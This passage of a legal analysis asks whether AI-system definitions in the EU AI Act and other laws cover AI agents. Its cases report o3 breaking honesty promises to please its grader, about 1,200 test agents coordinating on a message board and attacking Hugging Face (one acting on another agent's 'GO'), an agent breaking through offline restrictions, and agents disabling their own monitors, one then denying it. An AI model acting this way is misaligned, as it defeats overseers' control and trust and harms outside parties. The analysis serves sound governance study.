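| 1 | an agent with a frozen model stays the same | agents took notes and wrote their own procedures, and did better as a result | tests |
| 2 | a system pursues goals that people gave it | a model favoured whatever it believed would score well | tests on unreleased training versions |
| 3 | the thing to regulate is one system | about 1,200 agents meant to work alone made contact and organised themselves | a real attack that grew out of an internal test |
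| 4 | the maker decides how independent a system is | users loosened the controls, and agents read instructions too broadly | real use, by customers and inside OpenAI |

### Case 1: the model is frozen but the agent changes

Companies usually freeze an agent's model at release, because retraining is expensive and every new version needs fresh safety checks. The agent can still change if it writes things down. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested this with 97 customer service tasks at a simulated bank. The agent had to find the bank's rules by searching about 700 policy documents, and it solved a task only if the bank's database ended up in exactly the right state. It attempted every task four times, in one of three versions:

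- **No memory.** The agent could search the policy documents but kept nothing between attempts.
- **Verdicts.** After each conversation, the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, and wrote a short rule for next time.
- **Corrections.** After a failure, the agent also saw the correct sequence of actions before writing its rule.

With the open model Mistral Large, verdicts raised the success rate to 1.6 times that of the version without memory, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. The version with corrections solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the version without memory never solved. With Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, corrections raised the success rate from about 25% to 40%, and both models stayed unchanged throughout.

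These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, and they retested the agent on the tasks on which they had just corrected it. Real customers seldom come back with an identical problem. For a legal definition, though, the size of the gain matters less than the fact that an agent with an unchanged model handled the same request differently because of a rule it had written itself.

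The notes also helped models that had not written them. Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22 percentage points when it read notes written by Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude's rose by about 7 points with Mistral's notes. Any agent connected to the same store can read what the others have learned, so one user's agent may change because of another user's feedback.

Some agents write themselves programs as well as notes. In *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent playing a Minecraft-like game placed two blocks by hand to cross lava. It then wrote a short procedure for placing a block and used it three times. None of the agents got past the sixteenth milestone without self-written procedures that take images as input.

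*Memento-Skills* (2026) calls this "deployment-time learning", but the same technique can run before release. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), a second agent reads the records of failed runs and proposes changes to the first agent's notes. The researchers can then reuse the revised notes at no further cost. A company could do this in its laboratory and ship the notes as read-only, so its customers would get an agent that doesn't change. A lawyer judging whether an agent is adaptive after release would therefore need to know whether it can still write to its memory, as well as whether its model is frozen.

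### Case 2: the agent pursues a goal that nobody set

In reinforcement learning, an automated *grader* scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer hopes the model will learn to do what people want, but it may instead learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what people want.

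The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore gave models false beliefs that put the grader and the developer in conflict:

1. They generated thousands of fake documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other set the preferences are reversed.
2. They trained one copy of a model on each set, so that each copy would absorb its beliefs.
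3. They gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest with a supervisor.
4. They subtracted the rate of broken promises in the second copy from the rate in the first.

They could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model may recognise that as a test and act accordingly. A positive gap means the model follows the grader more than the leadership, and a negative gap means the reverse.

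| Version of OpenAI's o3 model | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The version from late in training often stated this choice in its written reasoning. The pattern also held for trivial choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over fourteen coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader over both users and OpenAI's leadership as training went on. To check the method, the researchers trained three other models to please a known party, and the method identified the right party each time. A model trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the original.

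OpenAI's staff built the grader and ran the training, so people caused this behaviour, but nobody chose pleasing the grader as the model's aim. In the promise test, the late version pursued that aim against what it believed its developers wanted. The user's request, the developer's intention and the goal that best explains the model's conduct differed, so a lawyer would have to decide which one counts as "the objective".

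This evidence is limited because the o3 versions came from a training run without safety training, and OpenAI did not release them. Højmark and colleagues also restrict their claims to the kinds of task they tested, since a model may optimize for the grader's approval in coding but not in ordinary conversation.

Anthropic (2026) tested models from six companies in simulations and distinguished *harmful compliance*, in which a model carries out a user's harmful request, from *agentic misalignment*, in which it pursues a motivation of its own. A definition that assumes human-defined objectives still fits harmful compliance, because a person specified the goal.

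### Case 3: separate agents form a group

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, using tens of thousands of agents that each had their own task and were meant to be isolated from one another. Many had faulty tasks that were impossible to complete. Some of these agents began looking for ways to cheat, and one set up a message board inside an internal service that the agents shared.

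METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two of the evaluation group's staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that roughly 1,200 agents then used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models that was unrelated to their assigned tasks.

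One agent in the group took on the role of coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it. Some agents put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to gather information for the rest. Together, the agents reached results that METR thinks no single agent could have reached.

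Agents also took goals from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused after recognising that its instructions did not cover an attack on a real company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. Other agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

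The motive resembles Case 2. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they had obtained it by a shortcut and believed the scorer would check how they got it. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so hundreds of agents acted on a false belief that no researcher had planted.

The break-in had an outside victim, but it started in an internal test with weaker safeguards than OpenAI gives its customers. OpenAI later found that the usual ChatGPT set-up could cut a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during this test by more than a hundredfold. The investigators were on site for only six days and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable", so the finer figures are estimates.

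The group is awkward for a lawyer because it had no maker. OpenAI built and ran every agent in it, using more than one model, but nobody designed the combination, gave it a purpose or decided which agents belonged to it. By contrast, OpenAI also offers products in which a person chose to combine agents to cooperate on one task, and those combinations have an intended use. The July group would be even harder to describe if its agents had belonged to several companies.

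### Case 4: the agent's independence is not what the maker chose

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks its user to approve each action unless the user changes the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how customers use it. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one stretch of work in a thousand also rose, from under 25 minutes to over 45. This rise was smooth across new model releases, which suggests that users' habits explain part of it.

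Experienced users still paid attention, interrupting the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with about 5% for new users. They had mostly switched from checking in advance to stepping in when something went wrong. The study covers only one company's products, and much of it concerns programmers, who can often undo a mistake more easily than a bank can.

In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) argue that an agent's autonomy comes from its instructions, its permissions and the code around the model, and Anthropic's figures support this. They also argue that autonomy is not a matter of degree, because the real change happens when software starts to run a model in a loop. That seems too strong, because Claude Code runs in the same kind of loop whether or not it stops for approval, yet a user who turns approval off gives it more independence.

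In other incidents, the user changed nothing. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, quotes OpenAI's account of a model that had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The public project it was working on had instructions for contributors to submit results to the project's page. The model followed the project's instructions and spent about an hour getting past the restrictions that kept it offline. People had written both sets of instructions, but none of them had authorised the model to break through the restrictions.

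Two more cases occurred inside OpenAI in October 2026, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). One agent, told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system. Three days later, another removed its own monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI has not worked out whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tending to evade monitoring. In both cases, the agent ended up with less supervision than OpenAI had designed, and no user had asked for that.

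### Grading agents by degree

All four cases involve properties that come in degrees and can change, whereas most legal definitions only ask whether a property is present. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, offer a finer description. They grade an agent from 0 to 5 on four dimensions:

- **autonomy**, how far it acts without outside direction or control;
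- **efficacy**, how much it can change its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter to people;
- **goal complexity**, from no goal, through goals that it must break into parts, to goals that it generates for itself;
- **generality**, the range of tasks that it can handle.

They then grade four products:

| Product | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
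| AlphaGo, which plays Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy but very different efficacy, since AlphaGo can only affect a game. Singapore's guidance draws a similar distinction between an agent's autonomy and its action-space. The grades also show where Case 4 happens. Without any change to the model, an invoice agent's autonomy rises if a company lets it send e-mails that a clerk used to approve, and its efficacy rises if the company then lets it issue refunds.

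The efficacy scale does not fully cover software agents. It distinguishes simulated settings, settings where the agent acts only through people, and physical settings where it handles tangible objects. An agent that pays a bill or breaks into a server does not fit any of these exactly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the scale as initial guidance and suggest that speed and reversibility might be worth adding.

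The framework deals less well with Cases 2 and 3. Goal complexity measures how difficult a goal is, not whose it is, so an obedient model and a reward-seeking one could get identical grades. The framework also grades only one agent at a time. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 scholarly works, lists coordination with other agents among the attributes of agentic AI. That attribute would describe an agent's ability to cooperate, but the July group would still need its own grade.

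The same review cites an older idea of autonomy from Russell and Norvig's textbook, in which an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge rather than on what it has learned itself. By that definition, the bank agent in Case 1 would gain autonomy with every useful note, even if it still needed permission for each transaction, while its autonomy would stay the same on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale. A statute that grades autonomy without defining it could be read either way.

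Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that an agent's grades change with its tools, memory and deployment, and ask when one agent becomes a different agent. They recommend reassessing agents regularly in each setting where people use them. An annual review might be enough for a self-driving car, but it would be too slow for an agent that writes itself a new rule after every conversation, or one whose user can switch off approvals at any time.

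## Do the definitions still cover such agents?

Most of the definitions cover an AI agent no matter what it has learned or which goal it is really pursuing. They are much harder to apply to a group of agents that nobody put together. The table applies nine definitions to the four cases. For Case 2, the classification assumes that a company has built an agent on a reward-seeking model, since a model alone is not an AI system. For Case 3, the table applies the definitions to the July group as a whole, because its individual agents are no harder to classify than any others.

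"Clear" means the wording fits easily. "Arguable" means the definition probably applies, but a competent lawyer could contest it. "Doubtful" means it probably doesn't apply, or the text doesn't settle the question.

| Definition | 1. Agent that keeps notes | 2. Agent that seeks reward | 3. The July group as one system | 4. Agent with loosened controls | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU and Italy | clear | clear | doubtful | clear | adaptiveness is optional and objectives can be implicit, but nobody designed the group |
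| Brazil, Senate text | clear | clear | arguable | clear | close to the EU text, without "designed" |
| US federal, 2020 | clear | arguable | doubtful | clear | people gave each agent an objective, but gave the group none |
| Colorado, until 1 January 2027 | clear | clear | arguable | clear | any objective will do, and "designed" is absent |
| Colorado, from 1 January 2027 | clear | doubtful | doubtful | doubtful | the output must help to decide something about a person |
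| California | clear | clear | arguable | clear | objectives can be implicit, and a system need only be "engineered or machine-based" |
| China, generative AI rules | clear | clear | clear | clear | the models can generate text |
| Kazakhstan | arguable | arguable | doubtful | arguable | the model must be able to learn |
| Russia, 2024 strategy | arguable | clear | arguable | clear | results must be comparable to people's |

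A "clear" does not mean any duty applies. Brazil's text is still a bill, Russia's is a policy document, and the federal definition binds almost no private companies.

### The EU wording and the argument in Brussels

Three phrases in Article 3(1) of the AI Act keep agents covered. A system "may" be adaptive, so the bank agent in Case 1 qualifies whether or not its notes count as adaptation. Objectives can be implicit, and the Commission accepts that an observer may have to deduce them from behaviour, as Højmark and colleagues did to detect reward-seeking. The minimum autonomy required is so low that Claude Code meets it even when it asks before every action, because it works out the action and the user only approves or refuses. Turning approvals off puts it further above the minimum.

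A company can't argue that its agent stopped being an AI system when it stopped following instructions. The European Commission's guidelines could be read to exclude Case 2, because they describe AI systems as "designed to operate according to one or more objectives" and nobody at OpenAI designed a model to please its grader. But Article 3(1) applies "designed" to autonomy, not to objectives. The agent would also have the task its user typed in, and one objective is enough.

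In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page on its help site for companies, the European Commission calls the definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose AI model "sufficient to cover AI agents", so it sees no need for a separate category. It writes that an agent will "typically" be an AI system, and that it can't be more precise because people use the word "agent" for different things. It calls its views "only preliminary at this stage". The page gives the deadlines from the 2026 Omnibus, so the Commission seems to have updated it without dropping that caveat.

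In September 2025, Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, asked how the AI Act would apply to agents and whether the Commission planned a strategy for them. He cited their autonomous operation, their interactions with other systems and the risk of misuse (Bertuzzi, 2025, *How will AI agents be regulated under AI Act*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, replied with "preliminary observations". In November, Lagodinsky asked the Commission to clarify its position, warning that the definition may not capture agents' autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*).

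The word "typically" raises little doubt about the agents in the four cases, which all run on trained models. The textbook meaning of "agent" is broader and includes a share-trading program with hand-written rules, which may well not be an AI system because it infers nothing. The Commission is also cautious because a model becomes a system only with further components, such as an interface, but every working agent has such components around its model.

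Lagodinsky's doubt has a basis in the text, since the outputs listed in Article 3(1) are predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, but not actions. Suppose an agent pays an invoice. Its model produces a line of text with a payee and an amount, and ordinary software sends the instruction to the bank. A lawyer could say that the AI's output was only the text and that the other software made the payment. The definition would still cover the agent, because the choice of whom to pay is a decision, the list only gives examples, and a single output of the right kind is enough. But the distinction could matter for a duty that applies to a system's "output", so the doubt is stronger as a criticism of the duties than of the definition.

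MLex's *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems* reports that Virkkunen has also said agents fall under the Act "mainly" as having elements of general-purpose AI systems. Under the Act, a general-purpose AI system is an AI system that is built on a general-purpose model and can serve many purposes. "Mainly" therefore probably refers to which rules will matter most often. An agent that only books meeting rooms may not be general-purpose, but it is still an AI system.

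Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) drop the Commission's "typically" in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. They find that an agent "satisfies every element" of Article 3(1), and they consider the lack of a separate legal term for agents deliberate, because the Act regulates systems and not ways of building them. Their conclusion is right for the four cases but partly circular, since they define an AI agent as an AI system that also plans, uses tools and acts on its surroundings. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) are slightly more careful in *Regulating AI Agents*. They write that "most" agents can count as AI systems, and they criticise what happens after agents are classified that way.

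Nannini and colleagues use "full autonomy" to mean the fifth level of automation in an international standard on AI terms. They also exclude from their discussion any system that changes its own goals or intended field of use without outside control, which they call "the domain of science fiction". They wrote that in April 2026, three months before the attack on Hugging Face. The agents in that attack arguably never changed their goal, since they were pursuing a good score from the start, but the dismissal no longer looks safe. The EU result doesn't depend on it, because an agent that changed its own goals would still have objectives.

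### Does it matter if autonomy has no levels?

Osmond and Jego object to the phrase "varying levels of autonomy" because they regard running a model in a loop as a difference in kind. They think a chatbot and an agent that can edit a live database should not be placed on the same scale, as if they differed only in how closely someone supervises them. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) instead treats similar wording as progress and credits the OECD with recognising that autonomy is a spectrum.

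Article 3(1) covers agents on either theory, because it sets a minimum and a system that runs in a loop with tools is above it. Osmond and Jego accept this, since they describe the Act as treating an agentic system as an AI system. If a court adopted their theory and took "autonomy" to mean "runs in a loop with tools", agents would be among the few products left in the definition, which would no longer cover a spam filter or an image generator that answers each request once.

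The objection has more force against laws that use levels of autonomy as a threshold. Osmond and Jego warn that regulators who reserve the term "agentic AI" for levels 4 and 5 of a scale create a safe harbour for agents at level 3, which may already use tools and act over many steps. None of the nine definitions uses levels this way. Kazakhstan's three classes of autonomy come closest, but they only sort systems that the law already covers.

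Read literally, California's wording covers only systems whose own autonomy varies. Claude Code still qualifies, because its autonomy increases when a user switches approvals off.

Osmond and Jego propose their own definition, which handles the four cases less well than Article 3(1). They define an agentic system as one that pursues "defined goals", adapts to human feedback and operates "within prescribed instructions and guardrails". The July agents broke through their guardrails, and the late version of o3 broke an explicit promise to be honest. On a literal reading, both would fall outside the definition because they misbehaved. Osmond and Jego presumably mean that developers prescribe the guardrails, whether or not the agent respects them, but a company's lawyer would have good reason to argue for the literal reading.

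### Do notes count as self-learning?

Nannini and colleagues think that "self-learning capabilities", the phrase in recital 12 of the AI Act, covers an agent that accumulates memories or adjusts to feedback. Osmond and Jego disagree, arguing that the model's weights stay fixed and that what people call memory is stored text that software retrieves and adds to the next prompt. On their view, a regulator that demanded a new assessment because an agent had "learned" would be reacting to a change that hadn't happened.

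They are right about the model but wrong about the system. The recital refers to a system that changes while in use, and the system in Case 1 includes the store of notes. The notes more than doubled one agent's success rate, so it would be strange to say that the system had not changed. The Commission's guidelines also describe adaptiveness partly as finding patterns or relationships beyond the original training data, and a rule that an agent derives from its own failures seems to qualify.

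Not every note does. Compare two that a bank's agent might keep:

- "Ms Okafor prefers e-mail to phone calls."
- "If a customer reports a stolen card, freeze it before opening a dispute."

The first is a record, like a field in a customer database. The second changes how the agent treats every later customer with the same problem, so it is closer to learning. Most stores will probably contain both kinds, and a lawyer trying to show that an agent was adaptive would look for the second.

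The answer could decide coverage under only one of the nine definitions, Kazakhstan's. Under the strict reading of that law, a model must be able to learn after release, and the bank agent's model could not, because its notes were stored outside the model. The bank's opponent could reply that the law defines a model as a "software product", which might include the memory as well as the weights. If that argument worked, an agent that can write new notes would qualify, while the same agent with read-only notes would not, even though both might handle today's customers identically.

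The broader reading of the Kazakh definition counts learning before release and is probably closer to what the drafters intended. It covers the agents in Cases 1, 2 and 4, with or without notes. Case 4 depends on this reading most, because an agent whose user loosens its controls becomes more independent without learning anything. The change would therefore affect its class of autonomy but not whether it is an AI system.

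### "Human-defined objectives" when the goal changes

The 2020 federal text still contains the phrase "human-defined objectives", so its coverage of Case 2 is only arguable. Lawyers disagree about who sets an agent's goals. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) hold that only the human user has *goal autonomy*, the power to choose the aim, while the agent has *solution autonomy*, the power to choose the means. On this view the federal phrase fits every agent, since a person always starts the job.

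Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, disagree. They argue that agents pursue goals of their own, which come from a mixture of training, standing instructions, users' requests and accumulated memories that no person fully controls or observes. Reward-seeking in o3 is good evidence for their argument.

The disagreement matters less once the federal phrase is read closely. Suppose a company tells an agent to repair a failing program, and the agent instead edits the test so that it always passes. "For a given set of human-defined objectives" could mean any of these:

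1. The system can work towards at least one objective that a person gave it. The agent qualifies, because the company asked for a repair.
2. The particular output must serve a person's objective. The edited test served only the score, so the agent would be AI when it did honest work and not when it cheated.
3. Every intermediate goal must come from a person. Hardly any agent would qualify, since choosing intermediate goals is most of what an agent does.

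The first reading is the best one, because "can" in the federal text describes an ability, not each use of it. The second reading would also make a product's legal status change from hour to hour. So the original instruction probably satisfies the phrase, even if the agent sets its own later goals. Case 2 remains "arguable" because a defendant has a reasonable argument from the text and no court seems to have ruled on it.

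Reed and colleagues would presumably treat the July attack in the same way. They cite it while discussing agents that break free of constraints to reach a goal, so the attack counts as a means to a goal. METR's findings fit this only in part, since most of the agents already had their answers and attacked to find out how the scorer worked. But the first reading also covers each agent individually, because people had given each one a task.

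Agents that work for other agents are harder to fit within the definitions. Arbel and colleagues mention Kimi K2.5, a model whose maker advertises that it can direct up to 100 sub-agents. If an invoice agent creates a helper and tells it to find a customer's finance manager, an agent has defined the helper's objective, so the helper, considered alone, fits "human-defined" poorly. Walker's proposed wording, "direct or indirect human-defined objectives", would cover the helper, since its task traces back to a person's request. Under the present text, it is sensible to treat the invoice agent and its helpers as one system and ask only whether a person gave that system an objective.

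### One system, many or none

Treating a group of agents as one system works well when somebody built the group. If a firm sells a research product with one coordinating agent and ten assistants, it has designed a single product with a single use, and that product would fit every definition in the table that covers its agents separately. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a multi-agent system as one computer-based system composed of several interacting agents. A 2025 European Commission report defines agentic AI as such a system. Osmond and Jego object that the number of agents has nothing to do with how much a program can do by itself, and the Commission's help page does not adopt the report's definition.

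Arbel and colleagues show how quickly it becomes difficult to count AI agents. In their story, set in 2030, a person asks Claude to speed up a slow internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service running on a GPT model and sends out small Qwen agents to examine the router. Months later the FBI arrives, because the resulting system has been using a defence contractor's network. The Claudes could be one agent, since they started as identical copies, or eighteen, since each had its own task and memory. The GPT service could be a separate agent because another company made it, or part of the same agent because it worked so closely with the rest. Arbel and colleagues want the law to treat AI systems as one agent when they share a stable and coherent set of goals, so that penalties reach the right agent.

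Definitions of AI systems don't need to go that far, because they classify products. If ten thousand people open the same chatbot, its maker has supplied one AI system and not ten thousand. The July group gives three possible answers on this basis:

- **Many systems.** Each of the roughly 1,200 agents had its own task, worked by itself and produced outputs, so each could be an AI system. This is simple, but it treats every running copy as a product.
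- **One system, or a few.** OpenAI built one test set-up and ran it many times with more than one model. The agents are then separate runs, and the message board is an unplanned connection between them.
- **No additional system.** The group that formed on the board was neither a product nor a run of one. Nobody designed it to operate with any autonomy, as Article 3(1) requires.

The second and third answers are compatible, and together they seem to describe July most accurately. OpenAI had a few AI systems, and the group was something that happened among them. That is why the group's marks for the EU are "doubtful" at best.

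A lawyer could more easily argue that the definitions that omit "designed" cover such agents. Under the Brazilian Senate's text or Colorado's 2024 act, a machine-based system needs only to have some objective and to infer how to produce its outputs. A thousand computers running agents that exchange messages, share results and divide up work could be called such a system, and their common aim could be an implicit objective. The weak point in this argument is the word "system", which none of these laws defines. Two companies' agents that haggle over a price also exchange messages, but few people would call them one AI system.

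The federal text also omits "designed" but requires human-defined objectives. In July the agents gave one another assignments. A lawyer could try to trace these assignments back to OpenAI's original tasks, but the attack had nothing to do with those tasks.

For most purposes, the lack of a label for the group does little harm, because the agents' maker can still be identified and each of its products still meets the definition. It would do more harm with several makers. For example, if agents from five companies had met on a public message board, each company could truthfully say that its own system had done only a small part.

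### Definitions that depend on the task or the result

From January 2027, Colorado's definition depends on whether the technology helps to decide something about a person, not on the features that made the four cases difficult. It covers the bank agent, with or without notes, when the agent decides whether a customer's complaint meets the rules for a refund. It doesn't cover a coding agent that tries to please its grader or one that switches off its own monitor, because no decision about a person is involved. It doesn't cover the July agents either, because nobody used the private data they copied to decide anything about the people concerned. The definition would apply to the same reward-seeking model if it ranked job applicants.

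China's rules on generative AI also avoid the question of whether 1,200 agents are one system or many, but for a different reason. They define a technology, and all the agents ran on language models. Their duties apply only to public services, so they would cover a bank's public chat assistant but not a test inside a company.

Russia's phrase about searching for solutions without a preset algorithm is a good description of the agent in Case 4 that found a way past its offline restrictions. The definition also covers a "set" of technological solutions, which gives a lawyer some basis for including the July group as a whole. The requirement that results be comparable to human results is harder to meet. Even with its notes, the stronger model in Case 1 solved fewer than half of the bank tasks. If trained bank staff solve nearly all of them, the model's results hardly look comparable, and an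 agent might meet the definition only after it had learned enough on the job. A court could avoid this by comparing the kind of result rather than its quality, so Case 1 is rated "arguable".

### Agents that never went on sale

An agent can meet the EU definition and still fall outside the Act if the Act doesn't cover the stage at which the agent caused harm. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The question is whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test.

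Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, says in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) that there is no clear consensus. He describes the Act as "product legislation", built on ideas such as placing something on the market and putting it into service, neither of which describes an internal test. The Commission takes a wider view of the most advanced general-purpose models. It told Soares that their providers must assess and reduce risk from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also thinks the legal powers exist, but that the Commission's AI Office lacks the resources to use them.

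Article 3(63), which defines general-purpose AI models, excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This causes a problem for the Commission that is unrelated to autonomy or goals. The Commission can answer that the exclusion ends when a model reaches the market, and that its provider then has to account for its whole life cycle. That answer works for a model that a company later releases, or has already released and is testing further, but it works badly for one that the company never puts on the market, even if that model has broken into someone else's computers.

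Officials have already treated at least one escape as covered by the Act. According to Soares, Brussels has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about a May 2026 incident in which its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software packages. That supports the wider view, but it doesn't settle whether the Act covers a model that was never on the market, such as the late version of o3 in Case 2. OpenAI never released that version, so it could meet every other part of the definition and still fall within the research exclusion.

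## If an agent is covered, do the legal duties still fit it?

Meeting the EU definition brings few duties by itself. Most of the AI Act's duties depend on further terms: what a system is for, whether someone has substantially modified it, who counts as its provider and whether people can oversee it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that these terms tacitly rest on the assumptions that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that people in well-defined roles can share out the responsibility. They think these assumptions roughly suit ordinary AI but break down easily for agents.

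In an invented example, a 30-person architecture practice in Lyon subscribes to an office agent in January 2027. The seller has built it on another company's general-purpose model, and it can read and send e-mail, open files and write small programs for itself. At first it sorts the firm's e-mail. A year later it is shortlisting job applicants, although the firm has bought no new software.

### Intended purpose and an agent with no fixed job

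The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include those intended for the uses listed in its Annex III. One listed use is recruitment, including filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The provider determines what a system is intended for, particularly through its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. This works well for a CV-screening product, whose maker knows what customers will do with it, but the seller of an office agent doesn't know, because customers keep giving it new tasks.

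Gardhouse and colleagues describe it as unsettled whether a provider could avoid high-risk status by describing an agent modestly. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, if a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its intended purpose. A disclaimer is not enough if the rest of the marketing promotes the excluded use. A seller whose terms forbid recruitment but whose demonstration video shows the agent reviewing CVs would therefore have a high-risk system.

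This closes the obvious loophole, but it classifies the whole agent regardless of how a firm uses it. Without an exclusion, the office agent is high-risk from the first day, and a firm that uses it only for e-mail is the deployer of a high-risk system. With a consistent exclusion, the agent is not high-risk, although it can rank applicants just as well. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026) notes that reasonably foreseeable misuse does not, in itself, form part of the intended purpose. So an excluded use counts as misuse even if it is foreseeable. Sellers will presumably write the exclusion, since they give up little by doing so.

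Under the draft, putting a person in charge of the final decision also does not remove high-risk status, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. When several systems feed one decision, the Commission would classify the combination as a single system, as WSGR Data Advisor explains, so the office agent could not avoid high-risk status by asking a helper agent to grade the CVs.

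### When each duty starts

Suppose the seller has excluded recruitment properly. The practice's requests then have these effects:

| Date | New task | What the AI Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | sort the firm's e-mail | only what applies to every AI system: support for staff's AI literacy and no prohibited practices, both since February 2025 |
| March 2027 | answer clients' routine questions | the provider must design the agent so that clients know they are dealing with AI, a rule in force since 2 August 2026 |
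| June 2027 | book interviews with applicants whom a partner has chosen | probably nothing more, because this is a narrow procedural task |
| October 2027 | summarise each CV | possibly high-risk, but the high-risk duties have not started |
| January 2028 | score applicants and propose a shortlist | high-risk, with duties that started on 2 December 2027 |

The October row is uncertain because the Act exempts some preparatory tasks but never exempts a system that profiles people. A summary that lists someone's degrees is probably preparatory, while one that judges how well the person would perform in the job is probably profiling.

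The Digital Omnibus set the December 2027 date. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls its changes more cosmetic than real and thinks they only gave the EU more time.

High-risk systems already on the market by that date keep their grace period until their design changes significantly. A seller who had excluded no uses could claim the grace period, because its agent was high-risk all along. The Lyon practice probably couldn't, because its agent became high-risk only in January 2028. A small customer could therefore owe the duties before a large seller does.

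### When an agent becomes a new system

The Act's preamble treats a significant design change as equivalent in substance to a *substantial modification*, which requires a new *conformity assessment*, the check that a high-risk system meets the requirements. A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

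Three things might happen to the shortlisting agent in its first month:

- The seller replaces the underlying model with a newer one.
- The agent notes that the partners turned down three people without local experience, and starts ranking such applicants lower.
- The agent writes itself a script that calculates years of experience from CVs, and the script treats a career break as the end of a career.

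The first change is the easy case, because a company made it on a known date and could test the result beforehand. Nobody decided to make the other two. They could still be substantial modifications, since the definition does not require a person to make the change, and both could disadvantage some groups of applicants.

It is hard to say how specifically a provider must foresee an agent's changes. For systems that keep learning, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. If documenting that "the agent may write notes and scripts" is enough, no note or script would ever count as a modification, but if the provider has to foresee each script, the agent needs a new assessment every few days. Under a sensible reading between these two, the provider could specify which parts of the ranking the agent may change and which tests a new script must pass before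 it affects anybody, and only changes outside those limits would count as modifications.

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that asking whether a system has been substantially modified amounts to asking whether it is still the same system. In Ferrario's example, a hospital uses an AI system to sort emergency patients into high and low priority. During a disease outbreak, the provider retrains it every night for about a month and adds new fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation. The hospital's engineers also change it through a separate interface. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists that nothing important has changed, but many clinicians disagree and want a full reassessment.

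Under Ferrario's test, a system stays the same if it keeps its function, its requirements for working properly (accuracy, fairness, explanations and so on) and its measured level of success in meeting them. The hospital's system has probably become a new one, unless the provider planned for the changes. The third condition seems too strict for agents. The bank agent that solved more tasks after taking notes would be a new system because it improved, whereas under the Act, the change would matter only if it affected compliance or purpose. Ferrario also combines success on all the requirements into one overall level, so a gain in accuracy could hide a loss in fairness.

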